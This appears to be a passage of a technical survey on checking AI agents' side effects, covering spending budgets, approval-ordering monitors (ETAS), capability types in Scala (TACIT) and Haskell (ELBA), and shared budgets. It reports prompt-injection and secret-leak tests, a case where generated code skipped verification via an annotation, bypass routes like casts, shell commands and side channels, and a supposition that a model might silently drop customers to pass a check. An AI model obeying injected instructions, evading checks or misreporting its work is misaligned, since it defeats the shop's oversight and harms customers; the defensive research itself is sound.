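Many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the one before, so there is never a complete program to check. A customer's reply might lead to a refund, a question or nothing. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, points out that the next step in such a loop comes from an opaque model inference rather than an inspectable policy. To bound the whole task in advance, a checker would have to assume that the model might call any available tool any number of times. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that guarantees the safety of plans assembled this way before they run.

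Wei proposes plans that stay fixed until the agent issues a new version. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes rechecking the whole plan after every change as a strong baseline, and possibly the right choice for small plans. If there is a budget, each new program fragment has to fit within what remains. The meter reserves the fragment's bound before it runs and afterwards replaces the bound with the amount actually used.

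Suppose the agent handles the twelve orders four at a time, and three of them qualify for refunds of 30 dollars each:

| Fragment | Budget before | Bound | Actual cost | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orders 1 to 4 | (20, 500, 0) | (4, 200, 0) | (4, 30, 0) | (16, 470, 0) |
| orders 5 to 8 | (16, 470, 0) | (4, 200, 0) | (4, 60, 0) | (12, 410, 0) |
| orders 9 to 12 | (12, 410, 0) | (4, 200, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (8, 410, 0) |

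The checker accepts all three fragments, although it rejected the same work as a single loop. The total still can't exceed the budget, because each fragment stays within its bound and each bound fits within the remaining budget.

The shop can no longer be sure that the agent can finish the job. If every order qualifies for 50 dollars, the first two fragments pay out 400 dollars and the checker refuses the third. The agent can issue two more refunds, and the last two customers have to wait. A check of the whole program would have revealed the shortage before anyone was paid. The ban on deletions, however, is just as strong when applied fragment by fragment, because a limit of zero never gets used up.

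The method also depends on accurate records. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, reserves the maximum before each operation and settles afterwards. If it can't tell how much an operation used, it counts the full reservation as used. If the accounting fails after an irreversible payment has gone out, the system keeps the reservation on file until someone resolves it. Otherwise, the next fragment could spend the same money again.

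*Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests using templates to recover some of the lost assurance. Many tasks differ only in details, so developers could verify a template once and then check only that each new plan fits it. `handle` is a small template of this kind, with a grade of (1, 50, 0) for any order.

If an agent makes one tool call at a time, no fragment is longer than one call, so a runtime meter has to enforce the entire limit. The meter can read the size of a refund from the call's arguments, but the exact token use of a model call is available only after the call ends. *Agent Contracts* acknowledges that a call that uses many tokens can therefore overshoot the limit, after which its monitor can only stop later calls. A framework can refuse a call in advance when the cap is plainly too small for it. In a test in *Token Budgets* (2026), two frameworks each refused all 30 such calls.

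With a meter alone, the shop also can't be sure that related actions will happen together. The checker lets a fragment with grade (1, 50, 0) start only if both the email and the refund fit in the remaining budget, so the fragment can't run out of budget between the two. To get the same protection with a meter, the shop can have the agent reserve (1, 50, 0) for each order before it sends the email.

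## Requiring approvals and limiting the order of actions

Suppose the shop lets the agent correct a customer's record only after a supervisor has approved the change. It adds the tools `ask_supervisor`, which shows a proposed change to a supervisor and returns yes or no, and `update_record`, which writes the change to the database. Whether a program asks before or after it writes, its totals are one request for approval and one write. A grade made only of totals is therefore the same for both orders, so the rule "no write before an approval" needs a grade that keeps the order of events.

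*Temporal Verification with Answer-Effect Modification* (2022) describes an early system of this kind, which Skalka and Smith published in 2004. Their "history effects" represent sets of possible event sequences, and a compiler can use them to verify statements about what has already happened. Tan and colleagues' agent language, ETAS, applies the idea to tool calls and human approvals.

### Two records for each piece of code

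The ETAS compiler computes the set of effects that may escape each piece of code, meaning that the surrounding code or the outside world still has to handle them. It also computes an ordered summary of every action the code may request, built from single events using sequence, choice and repetition.

The two records differ because of handlers. A handler is code that intercepts a request and supplies an answer itself. Developers use handlers for dry runs, in which a stand-in returns a made-up confirmation and nothing real happens. Take a program that writes without asking, wrapped in a dry run:

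```
with dry_run(update_record):           # confirms, but writes nothing
    update_record(customer, change)
```

The write doesn't escape the handler, so the first record is empty. With only this record, the compiler would find no write to check against the shop's rule and would accept the program. A later check without the handler would catch the fault, but developers do dry runs to find such faults early. The second record still contains the request to write, so the compiler can apply the rule during the dry run too.

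ETAS makes the same distinction at run time. Its log has separate entries for actions that the program requested, that a handler intercepted, that took place and that the system denied. The dry run above would produce "requested" and "handled" entries, while a permitted live run would produce "requested" and "committed" entries. The system checks the rule when the program requests an action and again before the action takes place. A handler can therefore replace a write with a harmless stand-in, but it can't authorise a real write that the rule forbids.

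The two records suit different limits. A spending limit should count only refunds that escape, because ten 50-dollar refunds in a dry run cost the shop nothing. A rule about what the agent may attempt should use the record of requests. ETAS's first record is a plain set with no amounts, so it would need numeric grades to enforce the spending limit.

### Proved, rejected or checked later

In ETAS's notation, the shop's rule would look like this:

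```
+ask & +write & (ask >> write)
```

The first two parts allow the actions, and the third requires an approval request before any write. The allowances are necessary because ETAS denies every action that a rule doesn't list. An allowance is easy to forget. The paper's main example is a program that drafts a report. Its rule lists only approvals, file writes and emails, but the program also reads earlier reports from memory, so the rule would reject it if applied literally.

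The compiler turns the rule into a monitor, a small machine that changes state with each event:

| State | After "ask" | After "write" |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no approval requested yet | 1 | bad |
| 1: approval requested | 1 | 1 |
| bad: rule broken | bad | bad |

Then it feeds the program's summary through the monitor and keeps track of every state the monitor could be in. Consider a program that does what the shop wants:

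```
if ask_supervisor(change):
    update_record(customer, change)
```

The program's summary is "ask, then possibly write". The monitor starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when the program asks, and stays there whether or not the program then writes. The monitor can't reach the bad state, so the compiler has proved that the program obeys the rule, and no run-time check is needed.

If the program writes before asking for approval, the write can only take the monitor from state 0 to the bad state, so the compiler rejects the program.

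The third outcome arises when the program asks only about large changes:

```
if change.is_large:
    ask_supervisor(change)
update_record(customer, change)
```

After the if-statement, the monitor could be in state 0 or state 1. The write is a violation from state 0 but not from state 1, so the compiler accepts the program and adds a run-time check, called a residual monitor, just before the write. If the log contains an earlier approval request, the write goes ahead. Otherwise, the system blocks it and raises an error that the program can handle.

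| Program | Possible states before the write | Possible states after it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks, then perhaps writes | 1 | 1 | proved |
| writes, then asks | 0 | bad | rejected |
| perhaps asks, then writes | 0 or 1 | bad or 1 | residual monitor |

This resembles the unknown effect ¿ in gradual effect checking, except that the compiler finds the uncertain places and the programmer doesn't have to mark them. It also has the same drawback, which is that a write can be blocked after the program has taken other actions that depend on it. For example, the program may have already emailed the customer to confirm a correction that is then never made. The agent can avoid this by asking for approval before every change, which lets the compiler prove compliance in advance.

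Some rules need a residual monitor because they depend on values that aren't available at compile time. For example, the shop might require a supervisor's approval before any refund above 30 dollars. Because `order.price` is unknown at compile time, a single refund in the compiler's summary represents every amount from 0 to 50. Without approval, a refund of 20 dollars is allowed but one of 40 isn't, so the outcome is again uncertain. Tan and colleagues list the exact file path, the choice of account and the age of an approval as other facts that may have to be checked at run time.

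The paper states a theorem that an accepted program does not break the rule at any point in its run, provided that every residual check happens before the action it guards. It sketches the proof and leaves a computer-checked version to future work.

### Sequences as grades

The summary "ask, then possibly write" stands for a set of two sequences:

{ask, ask·write}

This grade is a set of sequences, a kind of grade that *On Graded Monads, Distributive Laws and Costrong Functors* includes among its examples. One such grade is within another if the second set contains every sequence in the first.

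The rule is also a set of sequences, so it can serve as the budget. If asking and writing are the only events, the rule permits the empty sequence and every sequence that begins with "ask". Both of the program's sequences begin with "ask", so its grade is within the budget. The compiler proves this by making the same comparison with states instead of lists of sequences.

A regular language is a set of event sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. Every regular language can be built from single events using concatenation, union and repetition, which correspond to sequential steps, branches and loops in a program. Gordon shows that any Kleene algebra, the abstract structure behind these operations, can be used as an effect system.

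Loops are much easier to handle here than they were for dollars, where an unknown number of passes led to an infinite grade. For example, a loop might ask about each customer's correction and write it if the answer is yes. The monitor starts in state 0 and is in state 1 after the first pass. A second pass leaves it in state 1, and so will any further pass, so the compiler only has to check two passes to cover any number of them. This calculation always ends because the monitor has a finite number of states.

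### Counting with states

A finite machine can also count, as long as the limit is fixed in advance. For "at most three emails", it needs five states:

```
0 --email--> 1 --email--> 2 --email--> 3 --email--> bad
```

The state's number is the count so far. All other events leave the state unchanged.

This method soon becomes clumsy. A limit of 20 emails takes 22 states, including the bad one. A limit of 500 dollars takes 502 if all refunds are in whole dollars. Tracking both limits together takes a state for every combination of the two counts, or 21 × 501 = 10,521 states, plus the bad one. If refunds can include cents, the total passes one million. The vector (20, 500, 0) expresses the same limits with three numbers.

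ETAS's monitors could count this way, but its notation for rules can't express a limit such as "at most three". A rule can only allow an action, deny it, require one action before another, or combine other rules with "and" and "or". ETAS does limit tokens and attempts, but its interpreter enforces those limits separately, and the formal theory leaves them out.

A finite machine cannot enforce a limit that can grow indefinitely. Suppose the shop's rule is that a customer's refunds must never exceed that customer's payments so far. The payments can add up to any amount, so the machine would need a different state for each of infinitely many possible balances.

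*Inferring Accumulative Effects of Higher Order Programs* (Nicola, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds a register to the machine to store a number, such as a running total. For the shop's rule, each payment would increase the register and each refund would reduce it, and a negative value would be a violation. Their tool analyses programs in a language like OCaml and looks for relations between the register and the program's variables. It verified 23 of 25 small test programs. The best of three existing tools verified 11, after the researchers translated the programs into a form it could analyse. The researchers assembled the tests themselves, partly from examples in earlier papers, because no suitable collection existed.

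The register makes it harder to check parts of a program separately. Most effect systems grade a piece of code on its own. Nicola and colleagues instead analyse it together with a description of what may have happened earlier, because the same refund can be harmless at one balance and a violation at another. A shop that checks a library function this way can't always reuse the result when a program calls the function in a new situation.

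For most of the shop's limits, it is simpler to give each program two grades, a vector for totals and a set of sequences for order. Gordon's framework allows such pairs, with each half following its own rules. A program passes if both halves are within their limits. The pair doesn't cover a rule that mixes the two, such as "ask a supervisor before refunds pass 200 dollars in total". That rule needs one machine that tracks both the running total and whether the program has asked a supervisor.

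### Asking for approval and receiving it

The monitor for the shop's rule moves to state 1 as soon as the program asks, whatever the supervisor answers. The compiler therefore also accepts this program:

```
ask_supervisor(change)                 # the answer is ignored
update_record(customer, change)
```

Its only sequence is ask·write, which obeys the rule even if the supervisor said no. In Tan and colleagues' examples, an if-statement tests the answer and either contains the action that needs approval or stops the program after a refusal. The program respects a refusal because of this if-statement, which the rule doesn't require. Another example is a loop that repairs code, with a rule that tests must run before the program merges the repair into the main version. A failed test run would satisfy that rule, but the program again tests the result itself.

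The ordering rule alone would not detect a handler that answers yes to every approval request. If a developer installs one and forgets to remove it, the log still shows a request before each write. ETAS separates the request, the yes-or-no answer and the permission to act, and a deployment can require further evidence before a write.

One remedy is to give the monitor separate events for "approved" and "refused", with only "approved" leading to state 1. Another is to have `ask_supervisor` return a special approval value that `update_record` requires as an input. Code that ignores the answer would then fail an ordinary type check, because it would have no approval value to pass to `update_record`. This works only if programs can't create approval values in any other way.

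A single approval can also cover too much. Once the monitor is in state 1 it stays there, so a supervisor's approval of one correction would allow any number of them. To prevent this, the monitor can return to state 0 after each write, so that every write needs a new request. ETAS's "before" can't express this rule, because it requires only that some matching request came earlier. Approvals also have to match what the program then does, since a supervisor who agreed to correct one customer's address has not agreed to change another's. ETAS can require an approval with a matching scope, but if the program learns the customer's identity only at run time, the scopes can't be compared until then.

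*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system with a `before` rule that can check what the earlier call returned and the current state of the database. In an example from a retail help desk, an agent may look up an order only after finding the customer by email address. The rule also requires that the search succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to that customer. Agent-C applies such rules while the model is writing a tool call. If the call would break a rule, the system makes the model produce another, so the method works for agents that make one call at a time.

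On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The perfect scores are not surprising, because a correct enforcer blocks every violation of the rules it receives. The increase in tasks completed within the rules, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5, is more informative. For these tasks at least, blocking a forbidden call didn't usually leave the agent stuck. But Agent-C never has the whole program in advance, so it can't warn the shop at the start that a job will need a supervisor halfway through.

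A supervisor may take hours to answer. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) can release, refuse or defer an action based on everything that has happened so far. It only has to act before an effect becomes irreversible, so it could hold a write to the customer database until the supervisor replies. A residual monitor that can only allow or block would have to block the write, and the agent would have to retry later.

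### The safety evaluation of ETAS

Tan and colleagues built a working compiler and interpreter for ETAS and evaluated its safety checks on three short programs. The first gathers material for a model's prompt and must not read a store of secrets. The second sorts support tickets and must not run shell commands. The third is the code-repair loop, which must run tests and request a review before merging. The compiler rejected definite violations, such as reading the secrets or breaking the required order, and left conditions that depend on run-time values to residual monitors.

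This shows that the checks exist in working software and catch some of the mistakes they were designed for. But three programs by a language's own designers are too few to estimate how many faults the compiler would miss in other people's code, or how often it would reject a correct program. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that the case studies don't yet show whether the logs would be complete in large-scale use.

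It is also unknown how often ordinary agent programs would need a residual monitor, and the answer matters a great deal to the shop. If most programs needed one before most writes, the compiler would decide little before the program ran, and ETAS would work much like a runtime monitor.

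## Getting a language model to write programs that can be checked

A compiler can check side effects only in a language whose types record them. Agents that write code mostly use Python, whose types don't record side effects. ETAS, the language of Tan and colleagues, is so new that models have been trained on almost no ETAS code. Two other groups use models to write Scala and Haskell, which are decades old, and have measured how well the models do this.

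### Write, check, retry

In both systems, the software around the model runs a loop:

1. The model receives a task and a list of tools with their types, and writes a program.
2. A compiler checks the program without running any of it.
3. If the compiler finds an error, the software sends the error message to the model and asks for another version. After a set number of failures, it gives up.
4. If the program passes, the software runs it.

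*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) shows why the check has to cover the whole program before any of it runs. In its example, an account holds 100, and the model has to write code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a whole number. The first line of the model's code subtracts 50, but the second returns a sentence instead of a number. If the software checked the result only at the end of the run, the 50 would already be gone, and a second attempt would subtract another 50. The compiler rejects both lines before either runs, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again.

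In Python, a refund program that sends twelve emails and then misspells `refund` would fail after the emails had gone out, and the retry would email everyone twice. The compiler prevents this by rejecting the program before it runs, but it can't undo the effects of an accepted program that fails partway. If the payment company goes offline after the sixth customer, six emails have already been sent.

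*Generative Compilation* (2026) points out that a model gets no compiler errors until it has finished writing a program, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. This matters for long programs, but probably not much for a dozen lines that pay refunds.

### Capabilities in Scala's types

Odersky and colleagues call their system TACIT, for "Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types". It runs as an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. The agent sends Scala 3 code to the server, which runs the code if it compiles. The code can reach files, shell commands and the network only through a library of typed functions.

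The library hands out capabilities. A capability is a program value that code can't forge and without which it can't perform a given effect. To write to a file, for example, a program needs the value that represents the file. In most languages a function can carry such a value around inside it without any sign in its type. Scala's capture checking, an experimental feature, adds the sign. If `f` is a file, a function that takes some text and writes it to `f` has the type

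```
String ->{f} Unit
```

where `Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest. The braces hold the capture set, which lists every capability the function might use. This is a latent grade on the arrow, made of a set instead of a number. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, holds no capabilities and has no side effects. Such a function is called pure.

A program gets access to files for the length of a block:

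```
requestFileSystem("/shop/complaints") {
  val letter = access("/shop/complaints/1041.txt")
  println(letter.read())
}
```

The capability covers one folder and expires at the closing brace. If the program returns `letter`, or a function that would read it later, the compiler rejects the program because the type of the returned value would refer to a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. In one experiment, an agent made this mistake by returning a list of open file handles. The library checks at run time that each path lies inside the folder and raises an error if it doesn't. The compiler doesn't check this because a program may build the path while it runs.

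Types also protect secrets. Say the shop keeps its customers' bank details in a folder marked as classified. When a program reads a file there, it gets the text in a wrapper, `Classified[String]`, that it can't open. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, and `map` accepts only pure functions:

```
details.map(d => d.trim)              // accepted
details.map { d => println(d); d }    // rejected
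```

The first line removes stray spaces and returns another wrapped value. The second line would print the bank details, and printed output goes back to the model, which runs on another company's servers. Printing needs a capability, so the function isn't pure and the compiler rejects it. A program that needs a summary of a classified letter can send it to a separate, trusted model, whose answer is also wrapped. The user can read the result on a private channel, where the agent receives only asterisks.

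### Closing the escape routes

Some features of full Scala would let a program bypass capability tracking. A cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having some other type, and reflection lets a program find and call code by name while it runs. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language that forbids casts, reflection, and annotations that switch off checks. Code in safe mode can use only libraries that are also safe.

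A developer can mark a library `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then treats it as safe without checking it. The documentation's example is a mail function that shows the user each email and sends it only if the user approves. An agent can reach the ordinary mail function only through this one. The shop would put its 50-dollar cap on `refund` in a library marked the same way, and safe mode would not check that the cap works.

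Safe mode doesn't track exceptions, the errors that stop a program partway. They can carry information out of a computation, but almost any line can raise one, so tracking them in types would be too cumbersome. The surrounding software catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values.

These prohibitions matter because the retry loop gives a model several chances to bypass the check. *TypePilot* (2025) reports a case in which an annotation let generated code skip formal verification. The model need not have intended to evade the check, since a program that skips it gets through.

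The software does not yet use the official safe mode. The README of lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code repository, describes a stopgap that searches the agent's code for forbidden patterns until the planned move to that mode. This search catches only the patterns on its list. The README also recommends switching off the agent's built-in file, shell and web tools, because an agent that still has them can bypass TACIT entirely. Computer-checked proofs cover the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say that a further proof is needed to establish the guarantees of safe mode.

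### Trying to make TACIT leak

Odersky and colleagues tested the protection of secrets on a sample software project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, for a total of 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or while posing as someone with authority. They ran each model through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with the secrets as plain text.

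| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No leak, secrets wrapped | 100% | 100% |
| No leak, secrets in plain text | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, secrets wrapped | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, secrets in plain text | 83.3% | 88.3% |

With plain text, Sonnet complied with two of the 11 malicious requests and none of the injections, while MiniMax complied with eight malicious requests and three injections. A trial counted as a leak if a secret appeared in the agent's output. The wrapper is designed to make that impossible regardless of the model's judgement, so its perfect scores mainly show that the implementation works. More surprisingly, the agents could still summarise confidential reports and anonymise employee reviews with the wrapper in place.

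The group also adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection with four simulated settings. They compared TACIT with CaMeL, an earlier defence in which the model writes its program before reading any data and a special interpreter tracks where each value came from. The table gives the share of user tasks completed.

| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro: CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro: TACIT | o4-mini-high: CaMeL | o4-mini-high: TACIT |
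|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Out of 963 injection trials per model, TACIT failed one, and that failure was due to how the trial was scored. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted its reviews, where the attacker had planted the name of another hotel. TACIT's completion rate is lower than CaMeL's in six of the eight comparisons, twice by more than 20 percentage points, so Odersky and colleagues are generous in calling the rates comparable. CaMeL's 1.4 percent is so far from its other scores that something specific probably went wrong there.

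The purity rule also probably contributed little to the good security scores in this test. According to the model's instructions, side effects inside a function passed to `map` run immediately, and such functions should be kept pure "when possible". Tools such as `sendMoney` therefore seem to have been exempt from the rule. The more likely reason for the good scores is that the main model never saw the text containing the attacks.

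### Whether models can write typed code

Odersky and colleagues tested whether writing typed code makes agents worse at completing tasks, using τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Three models attempted every task ten times with ordinary tool calls and ten times by writing Scala.

| Model | Airline: tool calls | Airline: Scala | Retail: tool calls | Retail: Scala |
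|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala did slightly better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 43.3 percent with its usual tools and 41.7 percent through TACIT, a difference of five bugs.

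Between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of the Scala snippets in τ²-bench needed a retry, depending on the model and the setting, and those snippets needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many of the errors were mundane. For example, a dollar sign marks a variable in Scala's interpolated strings, so a program has to write "costs $50" as "costs $$50", which a refund agent would often fail to do.

These results are good evidence that models can write typed Scala, even models that were not the strongest of their time. They are weaker evidence about the use of capabilities, because the published signatures of the airline and retail tools include none. For example, `cancelReservation` takes a reservation number and returns a reservation. The leak tests and SWE-bench Lite are more relevant because they required agents to request access to files. The small gains on τ²-bench could come from clearer data types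 or better error messages, as Odersky and colleagues suggest.

LACUNA, a later system from the same group, lets the model's program call the model again for parts of the task. It solved 76.0 percent of 392 τ²-bench tasks, about the same as an ordinary agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6 percent of the generated programs, so harder programs may contain more errors.

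*TypePilot* reports much worse results with a more demanding checker. None of the models it tested could consistently write code that compiled for Stainless, a verification tool that accepts only part of Scala. The models kept using ordinary Scala functions that Stainless lacks and made syntax errors. The paper suggests that a shortage of training examples may be the cause. TACIT avoids most of this difficulty because the code it accepts looks like everyday Scala. A checker for amounts should do the same.

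### A custom effect type in Haskell

Zhou and colleagues call their approach language-based agent control and their Haskell implementation ELBA. In their calculator example, the program could have no side effects. For an agent that needs a few, the developer defines a new effect type and a short list of operations that belong to it.

Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In simplified notation, its operations are:

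```
dblpSearch      : Text        → BibIO (List DOI)
dblpFetchBib    : DOI         → BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile : Trusted Bib → BibIO ()
```

A DOI is a paper's identification number. The agent's program must have type `BibIO ()`, so the program can combine these three operations with any calculation. Haskell's usual function for writing files has the effect type `IO`, which doesn't match, so the compiler rejects any program that calls it. The agent can't invent an entry either, because only `dblpFetchBib` produces a `Trusted Bib`. The same technique would stop programs from forging a supervisor's approval.

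On 100 citation tasks, the ELBA agent wrote 925 citations, and none had a wrong author, year or DOI. An agent with the same model and an ordinary web search tool wrote 1,002, of which 19 were wrong. For a refund agent, a developer would define a type `ShopIO` with `lookup_order`, `send_email` and `refund`. If the developer leaves `purge_record` out of the type, no accepted program can call it.

### Agents that call agents

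An ELBA agent writes a complete program in one go, so at first it can't react to what the tools return. To react to those results, it writes programs that call the `agent` function. For example, the bibliography agent can run one search, put the first result into a new prompt and call `agent` to decide what to do next.

These inner calls can't loosen the limits. If the outer program has type `BibIO ()`, an inner call that performs effects within it must also have a `BibIO` type, and the compiler checks the inner program against that type when the model writes it. The outer program can be stricter and give the inner call a plain text type, which forbids all side effects. It can't give the call an `IO` type, for the same reason that it can't write arbitrary files.

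Zhou and colleagues prove that any guarantee the host language's types give about the sequences of tool calls a program can make still holds after `agent` is added to the language. The proof replaces each `agent` call with an ordinary function that asks the model for a program, type-checks it and runs it. The language already allows such functions, so the existing guarantee covers the new programs. A generated program may contain further `agent` calls, so the proof uses induction on the nesting depth, which has a fixed limit.

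### ELBA beside CaMeL

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA against prompt injection in AgentDojo's Slack setting, with 21 user tasks and five attacks. The policies came from LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks how far a program's data can be trusted. For example, after a program reads an untrusted web page, LIO may block it from posting to a trusted channel. LIO does these checks at run time. The type check ensures only that every action goes through LIO, so this experiment tests a runtime monitor that programs can't avoid.

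The table gives the number of tasks completed, out of 21, when nobody was attacking.

| Model | ELBA with policies | CaMeL with policies | ELBA without | CaMeL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

ELBA's advantage over CaMeL with policies was measured on only 21 tasks, but it held in the larger runs. When Zhou and colleagues paired every task with every attack, using the simplest form of injection, ELBA completed 43 to 52 of the 105 pairs, while CaMeL completed 23 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long because its agents call the model repeatedly as they read data. Type errors led to few retries, with an average of 0.13 per run, and seven of 2,688 runs used up all their retries.

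Both systems resisted all the ordinary attacks even with the policies off, so those results couldn't show which system was safer. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a model that always obeys the attacker. Whenever an inner agent read text containing an attack, they deleted the agent's real instructions and left only the attacker's text. Each model had 735 runs. Between 114 and 310 attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351. Zhou and colleagues didn't include CaMeL in this test, but they expect its design would block the attacks too.

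The drop in completed tasks may be a more serious obstacle for the shop than the choice of language. Even without an attack, ELBA's agents finished fewer than half of the tasks with the policies on. Part of that drop comes from these particular policies, which restrict everything an agent does after it reads untrusted data. A cap on refunds would interfere less with ordinary work.

### What accepted programs can still do

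Odersky and colleagues list correctness as a non-goal, so permitted but mistaken actions, such as refunding the wrong customer, still pass.

External commands are a bigger hole. TACIT can restrict a program to a list of shell commands, but its types don't limit what a command does once it starts. An example in the library's documentation permits `python`, and a Python script can send email or delete files without any trace in the Scala types. Even testing tools carry this risk. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) note in *Authority Is Not a String* that the test runner `pytest` loads code from the project it is testing, which an attacker may have written. Both they and TACIT's developers recommend running such commands in a sandbox. The refund agent doesn't need external commands, so the shop can permit none.

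Bouras and colleagues also show that capabilities can help agents that don't write programs. Their system compares every tool call at run time with a list of permissions stored outside the model, and each sub-agent has its own list. Injected instructions took effect in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 under three looser arrangements. The system completed 68 of 75 repair tasks, about as many as the others.

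Side channels are harder to close. A program that isn't allowed to print a customer's balance could still run slowly if the balance is high and quickly if it is low, so anyone timing it could tell which. TACIT isn't designed to prevent this.

Someone also has to write the typed interfaces. TACIT's shared library, which every agent can reuse, is about 1,000 lines of Scala. The interfaces for the airline and retail tools took a few hundred lines each, about as long as the JSON descriptions they replaced. Agents can draft these interfaces for people to review, but the shop would still need one of the few programmers who understand capture checking.

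### Adding amounts

TACIT and ELBA limit which effects a program can have, but not how many. When Odersky and colleagues write of code staying within its "budget", they mean a set of capabilities. Their `sendMoney` function takes an amount, but nothing adds up the amounts across calls. They suggest that the library could one day limit rates at run time.

To enforce a 500-dollar limit in TACIT, the shop could represent the money as a value that the program uses up. Scala's *Separation Checking* describes `consume` parameters, which make a value unusable once the program has passed it to a function. This makes it an affine value, one that a program can use at most once. Each refund would then take the current budget and return a smaller one:

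```
val b1 = refund(b0, 1041, 50)    // b0 is used up
val b2 = refund(b1, 1042, 50)    // b1 is used up
val b3 = refund(b0, 1043, 50)    // rejected: b0 is already used up
```

By itself, this only stops a program from spending the same budget twice. If the remaining amount is an ordinary number inside the value, `refund` has to check it at run time, as a meter does. For the compiler to reject an overspend, the amount has to be part of the type. `refund` would then accept a `Budget[n]` only if n is at least 50, and return a `Budget[n - 50]`.

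Scala's current rules exempt shared capabilities from separation checking, so the budget would have to be an exclusive capability, unlike the four in TACIT's library, which are all shared. According to the documentation of *SepCheck*, the part of Scala's compiler that enforces these rules, a program can't consume a value in a loop, so the refund loop would have to become a library function that takes the whole list and a budget large enough for all of it. Separation checking is also less mature than capture checking, which is itself experimental.

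ELBA would need less new design, because Zhou and colleagues name graded types as a natural extension and Haskell programmers already work with monads. The developer would replace `ShopIO` with the graded type `T[m]`, and `bind` would add the grades of successive steps. Haskell's compiler can add and compare whole numbers in types when their values are known. But Haskell's standard loop functions don't accept graded types, because they require every step to have the same effect type as the whole loop, so the library would have to supply its own versions.

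The theorem about `agent` calls would carry over. "At most 500 dollars" is a statement about sequences of tool calls, so if the graded types guarantee it for ordinary programs, they guarantee it for programs that call agents. An agent call would have a grade, like any other tool call. A program that emails one customer, refunds at most 50 dollars and leaves the rest of the job to an inner agent could give that agent the type `T[19, 450, 0] ()`. The type has to be fixed before the refund runs, so if the refund comes to only 30 dollars, the inner agent doesn't get the unused 20.

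Neither group has tested how models respond to an error message about an amount. A missing dollar sign has an obvious correction, but a program that could pay out 600 dollars against a limit of 500 needs a new plan. A model might cap the number of refunds and report who was left out, or it might drop the last two customers from the list without reporting it, and the compiler would accept either program.

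## Dividing one budget among several agents

Two agents that may each make one purchase can buy two things between them. Wei and Xiong use this example to show that limits on individual agents don't limit the task as a whole. The shop has the same problem if it uses two refund agents to clear its backlog and gives each the full budget of (20, 500, 0). Together they can send 40 emails and pay out 1,000 dollars without either agent exceeding its limit.

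Microsoft found this bug in TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend on model calls. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes under a shared cap of $2. Each process counted only its own spending, so together they could have spent $4 without failing a check.

Telling agents the running total doesn't reliably keep them within a shared budget. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. The team went over the limit in all five runs without a live count, and in four of five when the agents could see one. It never went over when the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, though the design guaranteed that result. The four overruns with a visible count are a good reason not to rely on the agents' restraint.

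Preventing limits from growing as agents delegate isn't enough to cap total spending either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) allows every ceiling in an agent's budget only to decrease along the chain of delegation. A parent with $500 could obey that rule and still give two helpers $400 each, for a total of $800. The design also has trusted infrastructure record earlier actions, and only such a record could catch the overspending.

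### Splitting a budget without copying it

The shop can instead split the budget into two halves of (10, 250, 0). The checker then compares each agent's program with that agent's half. If the programs have grades g₁ and g₂, and both fit, then

g₁·g₂ ≤ (10, 250, 0)·(10, 250, 0) = (20, 500, 0)

The total is the same whether the agents work in turn or at the same time.

Splitting a budget can stop an agent from finishing its work even when the full budget would be enough. Suppose ten customers are each owed 50 dollars, and eight of them are on the first agent's list. The full budget covers all ten, but the first agent has to stop after five because its share has run out.

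The split protects the shop only if neither half is copied. A third agent with a copy of the first agent's half could pay out another 250 dollars. Programs can freely share a limit of zero or a set of permissions, because neither gets used up, but an amount that can be spent must be stored in a value that can't be copied.

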